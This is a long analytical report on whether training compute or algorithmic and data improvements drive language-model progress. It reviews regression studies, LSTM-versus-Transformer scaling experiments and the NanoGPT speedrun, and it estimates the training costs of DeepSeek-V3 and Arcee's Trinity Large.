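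A separate Epoch AI table gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI inferred that figure from benchmark scores, so it is a poor way to test how much scores depend on compute. It is also probably too low, because Epoch AI has since concluded that GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute than GPT-5, which it speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵.

Because the figures for closed models were shaky, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. They report that compute remained the main source of progress. The best late model in this version is DeepSeek-V3, listed at 10^25.8 FLOP, but that figure appears too high. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure matches the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP obtained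 by counting all the parameters. The rule of thumb requires counting only the active ones, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-eighteenth as much.

The table shows how much of each model's improvement over Llama 2 70B compute can account for, using the study's slope of 0.79.

| Model | Basis of the compute figure | Growth in compute | Log-odds from compute | Total rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
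| GPT-4.5 | Guessed parameters and tokens (the study) | 5,000× | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Estimated cluster and duration | 150–700× | 1.7–2.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Inferred from benchmark scores | 80× | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | All parameters (the study) | 80× | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Active parameters only | 4× | 0.5 | 1.8 |

On any of these estimates, compute still accounts for most of GPT-4.5's improvement, though perhaps 70 to 90% rather than more than 100%. The hardware-based estimates also remove most or all of the model's strange inefficiency. But better methods and data must explain most of DeepSeek-V3's improvement, because it scored 73% with about four times Llama 2's compute. The slope of 0.79 is uncertain, and correcting the compute figures for the largest models would probably make it steeper, which would attribute somewhat more of the improvement to compute.

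MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, repeats the 80 to 90% figure. No other team appears to have re-estimated the equation with better compute data.

### Getting a low score cheaply

Mertens and colleagues ask how little compute a model below the frontier needs to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after the correction for guessing. This threshold is very low. Most questions offer ten answers, so guessing alone would get 10% right, and a corrected score of 15% means getting roughly 23% right.

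Google's Flan-UL2 passed it with 10^23.1 FLOP near the start of the sample. By the end, the smallest model from a major developer to pass it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less. Shared progress contributed 0.7 points of log-odds and Nvidia's advantage over Google contributed 0.8, so the saving came about equally from shared methods and from whatever Nvidia did better.

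Nvidia did better partly by starting with a bigger model. It made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left, with the larger model as its teacher. 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, which covers the retraining but not the training of the original model. A developer without a large model of its own could use this method only by starting from someone else's.

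The study counts teacher models and high-quality datasets as secret sauce, so the company effect reflects these resources as well as cleverness. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's compute total should include the compute that went into a large model that generated its training data. It should when estimating how much compute it takes to create an ability from scratch, but perhaps not for a follower with access to a strong model that someone else has already trained.

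With small developers included, the reduction grows to about 8,000-fold, though the researchers don't show the models behind this figure. If the starting point is again Flan-UL2, the model that used the least compute took about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the 10²⁰ operations per $1,000 that Gundlach and colleagues assume, that would cost less than $200. It is very unlikely that anyone trained such a model from scratch for that price. More plausible explanations are that it learned from a stronger model, that it was trained on questions similar to the test's, or that its compute was recorded incorrectly.

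Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Compute's share of the best model's score barely changed, from 75% at the start to 73% at the end, while shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. They suspect that some developers concentrated on mathematics. The second analysis shows that the results don't depend on one subject, but it can't correct errors in the compute estimates, which both analyses use.

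### Does scarcity make labs efficient?

A lab with little compute has good reason to try a risky method that might save a lot of it. Epoch AI points out that a leading lab may prefer a familiar method, because a failed experiment on a much larger training run costs much more. If this effect were strong, small developers should get more capability from each unit of compute than large ones.

The study instead found that all ten major developers had positive company effects, meaning they scored higher than small developers for the same compute. The table converts the published effects into compute and shows which are statistically significant at the 5% level.

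| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Distinguishable from them? |
|---|---:|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | No |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |

Efficiency estimates are least certain for the developers that matter most at the frontier. OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about one-fifth to more than 500 times the efficiency of small developers. Its models are so much larger that the comparison depends almost entirely on the estimated slope for compute.

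The baseline group is also a poor stand-in for labs such as Moonshot or DeepSeek. It consists of developers whose models use little compute, whatever their budgets, and it probably includes many hobbyists who fine-tuned someone else's model. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's style or its knowledge of one subject but left its MMLU-Pro score unchanged or lower. The results therefore show that big companies beat the average entrant on a public leaderboard, but not that they beat a skilled team with a tenth of their hardware.

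01.AI, a Chinese start-up far smaller than Google, has an estimated efficiency almost four times Google's. When Mertens and colleagues compared developers' efficiency with the size of their models, developers with larger models tended to look less efficient, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that either scarce or abundant resources make developers more efficient.

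Epoch AI gives other reasons to doubt that a shortage of compute helps developers. Researchers need compute to find out whether a method still works at scale, and rich labs can pay for better researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

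DeepSeek's place at the bottom of the table is surprising for a company famous for efficiency. A 2.3-fold efficiency advantage over small developers would do little to offset a leader's tenfold advantage in compute, especially if the leader is more efficient too. But the error in DeepSeek-V3's compute figure makes that model look 18 times less efficient than it was. How much this lowers the company's average depends on how many of its models have the same error. If half of them did, correcting it would raise DeepSeek's factor to almost ten, all else equal. OpenAI's factor would also rise if GPT-4.5 took less compute than the study's estimate, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of the two companies is more efficient.

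### Secrets that don't last

The study treats each company's effect as constant over time, so its equation can't properly capture a temporary advantage. If OpenAI discovers a method and its rivals copy it six months later, some of OpenAI's advantage goes into the leftover term for its first models to use the method. Once rivals adopt the method, the gain counts as shared progress. The study can therefore detect a developer that is consistently better, but it will understate the lead of one that keeps finding secret methods that rivals later copy.

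Reasoning training is the clearest example. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. By this estimate, that one innovation improved efficiency more than all the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured over the whole period. Other labs had their own reasoning models within months.

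The study leaves out o1 and nine other reasoning models because its compute figures cover training but not use. Including them hardly changes the Shapley shares, but progress at the frontier then depends less on training compute. Later releases show a similar pattern. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI regards this as temporary, because OpenAI could get large gains from a small amount of post-training, and once it had learned to do that at scale, its next flagship would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A small lab therefore could not have developed GPT-5, even though its final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

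Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a major developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Some of this gap reflects specialisation, since a model built for programming may do badly on an academic test. Some must come from bad data, because an error like the 18-fold one for DeepSeek-V3 is counted largely as a difference between models from the same company. Even if only a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale is real, that is a factor of 2.5, so a leader with good general methods can easily produce a model that a follower beats with less compute.

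A company's advantage also doesn't seem to hold at every model size. Nvidia ranks first in the full sample but last when only the larger half of the major developers' models is counted. A technique for shrinking models would produce this pattern, but so would measurement errors in one or two large models.

The estimate of shared progress is also unsteady. The estimated gain from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last is 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year, but all of it occurred between the first and second periods. Among major developers alone, the gain was only about twofold and statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Researchers surely kept improving their methods after mid-2024, so the equation probably attributes some of the later improvement to companies or individual models.

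When those developers' models are split by size, shared progress was worth about as much as a 50-fold increase in compute for the larger models and less than a twofold increase for the smaller ones. This difference would matter a great deal to followers if it were reliable, because it would suggest that new methods mainly helped large training runs. But each half contains only 61 models, and overstated compute for the largest ones would exaggerate the difference. In a separate test on the full sample, the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 to 0.80 points of log-odds between the first and last periods, a change small enough to be due to chance.

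## Experiments on whether better algorithms help small budgets as much as large ones

Comparing released models can't show whether new methods favour large training runs, because the developers with the most compute also have different data, staff and trade secrets. An experiment can hold those fixed by training an old design and a new one on the same text at several sizes, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and concluded that small models have gained far less than large ones from a decade of better methods. However, their training runs were tiny, and their most striking figures are extrapolations.

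### Parallel and steeper curves

By the scaling law described earlier, a language model's avoidable loss falls with compute roughly as

avoidable loss = *A* × *C*^(−α).

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line, and α sets how steeply it falls. Some methods lower the whole line without changing its slope, so they save the same fraction of compute at every budget. Others make the line steeper, so the fraction they save grows with the size of the training run.

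To express the saving as a number, researchers divide the compute the old method needs for a given loss by the compute the new one needs. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. If the old line has exponent α and the new one α′, the gain is proportional to

*C*^(1 − α/α′),

where *C* is the old method's compute. With equal exponents the gain is the same everywhere. If α′ is larger, the gain keeps rising with *C*.

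In the earlier example, a follower had 10²⁴ FLOP and a leader had 10²⁵, and a method as useful as four times the compute to both left the leader's advantage at tenfold. If a steeper method is instead as useful as four times the compute to the follower and ten times to the leader, the two have the equivalent of 4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method. The leader's advantage grows from tenfold to 25-fold, even though both developers learned of the same method and improved by using it.

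### Replacing one part at a time

The rate that Ho et al. estimated implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach et al. first tested how much individual innovations contributed to that gain. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for an older equivalent, retuned the size of the training steps, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

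| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|---:|
| SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding | Marks each token's position in the text | 1.44× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrink the training steps over time | Under 1.05× |
| Normalising before each layer, not after | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.87× |
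| AdamW | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.87× |

These modest gains don't multiply when combined. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.4, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T. Multiplying the gains claimed in individual papers therefore overestimates progress, especially since papers that introduce a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it.

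At this size, all the improvements they tested, including the Transformer, gave a combined 6.3-fold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brings the total to about 60-fold, which is still several hundred times too small to explain Ho et al.'s figure.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues then varied model size, comparing Transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can access earlier tokens directly. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 11 million parameters and the Transformers 1.6 to 29 million. The researchers trained all the models on the same collection of web text and put equal effort into tuning each design.

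The Transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. To reach a loss of 4.4, the LSTM needed 26 times as much compute as the Transformer. Based on the paper's scaling exponent, the Transformer needs about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to reach 4.4, so its advantage over the LSTM roughly quadrupled with a thirtyfold increase in compute.

No other change tested at several sizes altered the slope much. A "retro" Transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one, and so did a Transformer trained without AdamW.

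Extra compute reduces loss more when the scaling exponent is larger. The reported gains imply an exponent of about 0.066 for LSTMs and 0.094 for Transformers. A developer with ten times a rival's compute would therefore have about 14% less avoidable loss with LSTMs and about 19% less with Transformers.

### Dividing compute between size and data

The second scale-dependent improvement corrected earlier advice on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow together, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to demonstrate it.

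Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the correction without new training runs. The original and corrected rules lead to similar models at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge at larger sizes, so a small developer gained almost nothing from the correction. The table shows how much each change contributes at two larger sizes, compared with an LSTM.

| Source of the gain | At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | At 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
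|---|---:|---:|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 725× | 846× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | Almost 10× |
| Changes that help every size equally | 2.6× | About 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 89% of the total in the first column and 91% in the second. In the version of the paper that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the total is still 6,930-fold and the scale-dependent share is close to 90%.

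Small training runs gained much less. The first version of the paper gives a total gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that can't be right if a smaller run had already gained 26-fold. Gundlach has since put the total at 155-fold.

Scale-dependence also makes a rate of progress hard to interpret. If a company adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs, its methods would appear to get more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, even without any new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large modern Transformers would show efficiency growing 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to slightly older Transformers. A developer behind the frontier would get none of that 63% growth if its compute stayed flat.

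### How far the curves stretch

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, using roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 21,400-fold figure extrapolates the curves over six further tenfold increases in compute, so small errors in the slopes compound. The published totals imply that the gain rises about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If it actually rose only twofold, the gain after six such increases would be almost five times smaller.

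The extrapolation also stops well below the compute used to train the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues call 2 × 10²³ FLOP the compute frontier of 2025 because it lies on a trend line through notable models, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is more than 300 times higher.

Another weakness they acknowledge is that better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. An earlier study of speech recognition by Droppo and Elibol supports their result, since it also found that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs. However, the extrapolated 91-fold gain for 2017 is higher than the 60-fold gain that Ho et al. attributed to the same change in architecture.

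Ho et al.'s estimate of 22,000 only weakly confirms the experiments' total of 6,930. The gap between them leaves a factor of only about three for better data, better tokenisation and everything else the experiments left out, which seems too little. Ho et al.'s estimate is also so uncertain that many different totals would fit it. The experiments give good evidence that the Transformer helped larger runs more, but the thousandfold gains could easily be off by a factor of several.

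Better data is the most important omission. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to larger models and more data, with algorithmic changes starting to contribute more in 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired model designs from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo-2 with datasets of different ages. An older dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newest drew on far more of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text that improves a model. On a first reading, better data explained most of the progress, but the write-up calls that interpretation naive.

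If so, small developers may have gained more than the architecture experiments suggest, since anyone can download the best public datasets. Filtering may even help small developers more than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering improved small training runs but became counterproductive with enough compute. A small run can train on only a fraction of the web, so it benefits from using the best part, while a very large run may need all the available text.

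Post-training could shift the advantage back to large developers. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and Forethought reports that small models improve less and stop improving sooner. Forethought thinks the gains from post-training probably depend on scale, but says nobody has measured a curve like the one for Transformers and LSTMs.

### Progress at one fixed size

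The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, measures more directly how much better methods help a small developer. Entrants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, all using the same training text. Every record comes with its code and training curves, so outsiders can see what changed.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses these records and an estimate for the original GPT-2 to calculate that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The earlier experiments give almost exactly the same rate, since their 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP over eleven years also comes to 1.6-fold a year.

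The agreement is partly coincidence, because the earlier total includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which happened before the speedrun's baseline. For 2019 to 2023, the only years both cover, the experiments predict a 2.9-fold gain and the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. Speedrun entrants also tune for one model, one dataset and one target, and the speedrun's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. Gains were slightly bigger for the smaller models in the speedrun. Unlike the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, these everyday refinements don't seem to favour large runs.

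When Gundlach adds an allowance for better data and better use of it, the rate rises to about 2.2-fold a year. Much of that allowance is for better use. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten or more times, whereas a developer today would collect more text and use it once. Gundlach estimates that better data quality alone produced a two- to fourfold gain over the whole period.

Forethought spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025, which means efficiency doubles every 13 months. Over Gundlach's eleven years, it would double every 18 months. Both rates are much slower than Ho et al.'s estimate of a doubling every eight months, and most of the gain still comes from the one-time switch to Transformers.

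Slower progress at a fixed size would make government limits on training compute last longer. At 1.6-fold yearly progress, shrinking a training run from 10,000 chips to one would take almost twenty years, compared with a little over eight at threefold. Forethought therefore sees less need to restrict research if governments cap training runs. It expects restrictions on research alone to fail if training runs are allowed to grow, because at today's scale even a clumsy first attempt at a Transformer would beat an LSTM by such a large margin that someone would notice.

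Forethought also thinks the original experiments may have understated how much the gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a small part of the network for each token, as a twofold gain at every size. One later study put the gain at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and another put it at 20-fold at 10²⁰, and both found that it rises with compute. These estimates are too far apart to give a reliable number, but if the gain is large, labs with little compute would be among those that benefit. DeepSeek and Arcee both use the design in training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

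### What the headline rates contain

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies routes to human-level AI, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the well-known estimates of three- or fourfold yearly progress lump several things together. He estimates that core improvements since 2018, such as better network designs and optimisers, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. He attributes much of the rest to better data, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and engineering that makes fuller use of chips.

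Engineering gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year counts some of these gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If the company gets back to 60%, someone inside it would remember a 1.5-fold improvement. An outsider would see only more chips running at the same 60%, and would be wrong to count the 1.5-fold improvement in addition to the extra chips.

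As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, core algorithms 5 and engineering 2.5, which multiply to 600. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so their agreement with it shows only that his account is possible.

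One reader listed more than a dozen methods in recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including Muon, an optimiser that may give a twofold gain by itself. A member of the Gundlach team replied that their study covers only innovations up to mid-2023 and that they consider the later ones important. Byrnes first estimated core progress at three- to fivefold, then raised his estimate to tenfold after such comments. The same reader pointed out that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' capacity since 2019, which leaves little room for engineering gains. Byrnes accepted the figures, which fit his view that engineers work hard just to keep utilisation steady.

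In another reply, a commenter questions whether the baseline problem affects Ho et al. Their data include many models from after 2018, trained at different dates with different amounts of compute, so a regression can in principle separate the effect of newer methods from that of larger runs. But the commenter concedes that date and compute rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the first author of the original estimate, accepts that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of older changes.

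Gopher, which Google DeepMind built in 2021, used about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The critic took this as evidence of large gains that nobody can trace to a published algorithm. Byrnes thought data was a more likely cause, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Whichever is right, two years of published research had not been enough for the open developers to overcome DeepMind's private advantage.

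### Who can discover new methods

A developer that can't afford the largest training runs might still invent its own algorithmic improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it has taken to invent such improvements. Barnett used the technical reports for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors to list 36 pre-training innovations that the developers had used. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the capacity of the hardware.

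The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute to develop, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a brief test. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads a model across many chips, needed capacity equal to about fifty H100s.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Training GPT-2 took one or two times 10²¹ FLOP. That much compute costs less than $5,000 at the 2024 H100 rental price that Gundlach quotes, assuming 40% utilization. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in China.

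Barnett's figures cover only the published experiments. The authors may have used far more compute on failed ones, and other teams may have used still more to check that a method works on large models. The list also leaves out anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. But the figures may be too high in one respect, because researchers with less compute would have stopped unpromising experiments sooner.

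Discovering better algorithms is also getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute required grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the rise. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. 10²⁴ FLOP is most of the compute Arcee used to pre-train Trinity Large, its biggest model.

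In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) is more pessimistic about small laboratories. He separates compute-independent advances, which already help small models, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until a developer has a lot of compute. With a team at the University of Chicago, he tested several advances on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three compute-independent advances together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. One of the three, FlashAttention, makes chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP would be smaller. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no gain in training.

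The team credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale and attributes perhaps 99% of all historical gains to compute-dependent advances. Josephson argues that researchers without large clusters are badly placed to find such advances, because a valuable idea may look useless in a small test. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most independent researchers can get.

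The Transformer is a poor example for Josephson's argument because it already gave a sixfold gain in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues tried, and its inventors needed only one eight-chip machine. Chinchilla scaling is a better example. The Chinchilla rule and Kaplan's earlier rule recommend similar model sizes until training runs get large, and Kaplan's team got the rule wrong partly because they worked with small models. A laboratory confined to runs of 10²⁰ FLOP would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

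Compute-poor labs can do larger runs than that. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, about a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, and on weaker chips. Josephson considers V3's most valuable innovations compute-dependent, yet DeepSeek developed some of them itself. DeepSeek also developed five of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for the model, though that share may be inflated because companies tend to cite their own work. About a tenth of a leading lab's compute was evidently enough to discover methods that help at large scale.

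### With a tenth of the compute

The difference between small and very small budgets also matters for using new methods. By Gundlach and colleagues' totals, cutting compute from 2 × 10²³ FLOP to a tenth of that lowers the gain from 21,400-fold to about 8,000-fold. At 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155-fold. The loss matters for a lab like Moonshot, but it is severe only for individuals and academic groups.

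A larger problem for labs with little compute is that the headline rates exaggerate how quickly better methods alone would let them catch up. The table repeats the earlier calculations for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, using the rates at fixed size. The last column assumes that both developers increase their compute fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain | Months to match a fixed past model with flat compute | Constant lag if both expand |
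|---|---:|---:|
| 1.6× (methods only) | 59 | 13 months |
| 2.2× (methods and data) | 35 | 12 months |
| 3× (Ho et al.) | 25 | 10 months |

The slower rates of algorithmic progress hardly change the lag behind a moving frontier, because at those rates most of the leader's progress comes from extra hardware. But for a follower whose compute stays flat, the wait grows by 10 months at the 2.2-fold rate and by almost three years at the 1.6-fold rate. Both rates come from models far smaller than any that Moonshot or DeepSeek would train, so these delays are only rough estimates.

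Even so, they are much longer than the six- to eight-month lag of the best open-weight models on independent tests. Benchmark results also suggest that the compute needed to match a past score falls by a factor of five to twenty each year. Better architectures and optimisers can't account for a rate that high. If the rate is right, most of the difference must come from factors these experiments left out: post-training, specialised data, tuning for the tests, and the outputs of the leaders' existing models.

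## What smaller developers spent and what they got

Developers of open-weight models often publish a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, and some name the hardware, but few publish a full budget. The best-known figure, $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3, is an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for the final training run.

### A tenth of Llama's chip-hours

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, and would have lasted 58 days on about 2,000 chips. Josephson compares V3's total with the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took on the more powerful H100.

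V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama, a dense model, uses all 405 billion. Training compute depends on the number of parameters used per token, but a model can store what it learns in all of its parameters, so a mixture-of-experts model can be very large without needing as much training compute as a dense model of the same size.

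Josephson credits two other methods. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model keeps about earlier tokens, so long texts take less memory. Mixed-precision training does some of the arithmetic with shorter, less exact numbers, which chips process faster.

The published figures suggest that the mixture-of-experts design mattered most. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama. Dividing each total by its chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour for both models. DeepSeek did well to match the rate of Meta's H100s with weaker chips, but the elevenfold reduction in chip-hours came almost entirely from needing fewer operations. The two companies used similar amounts of text, but V3 uses about an eleventh as many parameters per token.

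Researchers had published the mixture-of-experts idea by 2017, so Meta could have used it too. The comparison with Meta is therefore between DeepSeek and an unusually expensive design, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek was eleven times as efficient as OpenAI or Google.

The comparison with OpenAI is less certain. DeepSeek added reasoning training to V3 and released the result as R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most of it for V3's pre-training. Its estimate for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. Epoch AI also thinks many claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

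R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, but in broader comparisons V3 trailed the leading models by almost ten months and an updated R1 trailed by 8.5. These gaps are close to the ten months that the earlier formula gives for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

### What a headline cost leaves out

*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI research tools, quotes the calculation behind the $5.6 million as 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Someone who already had DeepSeek's code, data and settings could have repeated the run for about that much, but DeepSeek had to develop them first.

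Arcee's Trinity Large has a higher reported cost than DeepSeek's V3, though it took only 40% of V3's compute. Arcee pre-trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, and The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost at roughly $20 million. That is about $12 per chip-hour, six times the rate in the DeepSeek calculation, so the total probably includes much more than rent for the pre-training run. At DeepSeek's price per operation, Trinity's 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training would cost about $2.2 million.

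Hardware trouble probably explains some of the extra cost. Arcee's chips averaged about 30% fewer operations per hour than DeepSeek's, although Arcee used the B300, a newer and much faster chip. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes several possible causes. The chips were brand new and kept failing, and early versions of the training software did not fully support them. Arcee also switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower, after the first runs became unstable.

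A lab also has to pay for chips between final runs. At $2 an hour each, renting 2,000 chips costs $35 million a year, so V3's final run accounts for about a sixth of a year's rent. The rest of the year goes to experiments, other models and customers. A company that buys its chips needs the money up front, and it still has to pay for electricity and buildings.

Experiments are probably the largest omission. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent much more on experiment compute than on final training runs. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the compute behind V3 would have cost well over $11 million. MiniMax and Z.ai could read published papers and study rivals' models, but they evidently still had to find out what would work in their own systems.

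The compute used for Arcee's trial runs is easier to estimate because Arcee released the models from two of them as products. It trained Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini on 10 trillion tokens each to test the data, design and software for Trinity Large. The two runs took a combined 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-operations rule, or 18% of Trinity Large's pre-training compute. This total excludes any smaller tests or failed runs.

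Several of Arcee's large runs failed. The router began sending too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, until the underused experts stopped contributing and the model stopped improving. Arcee lowered the learning rate and made other targeted changes, but each one only delayed the collapse. With little time left, it made six changes at once, including a new way to balance the experts that it had tested only briefly at very small scale. The next run finished without a sudden jump in loss, but Arcee had no time to test the changes separately, so it doesn't know which ones worked.

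DeepSeek had similar trouble with V4, its 2026 successor to V3. The loss repeatedly jumped during training, and returning to an earlier saved state did not prevent further jumps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a remedy in which the router chooses experts using slightly older parameters than the rest of the network. The remedy slows training by about 20% while it is active, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump and later returned to normal training. DeepSeek had the resources to investigate the problem during a run far larger than Arcee's, though it says it still doesn't fully understand why the remedy works.

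Staff can cost more than the final training run. FutureSearch puts Reflection's headcount at about 230 in July 2026. Paying each employee $200,000, the top of the range for junior researchers at DeepSeek, would cost $46 million a year, more than twice what Trinity Large cost.

Preparing training data can also take a lot of compute. DatologyAI, which prepared Arcee's training text, used language models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens, mostly by rewriting good web pages in other formats and styles. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If the generating model had 8 billion parameters, the job would have taken 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth of Trinity's pre-training compute. With a model ten times larger, it would have taken about as much compute as the pre-training itself.

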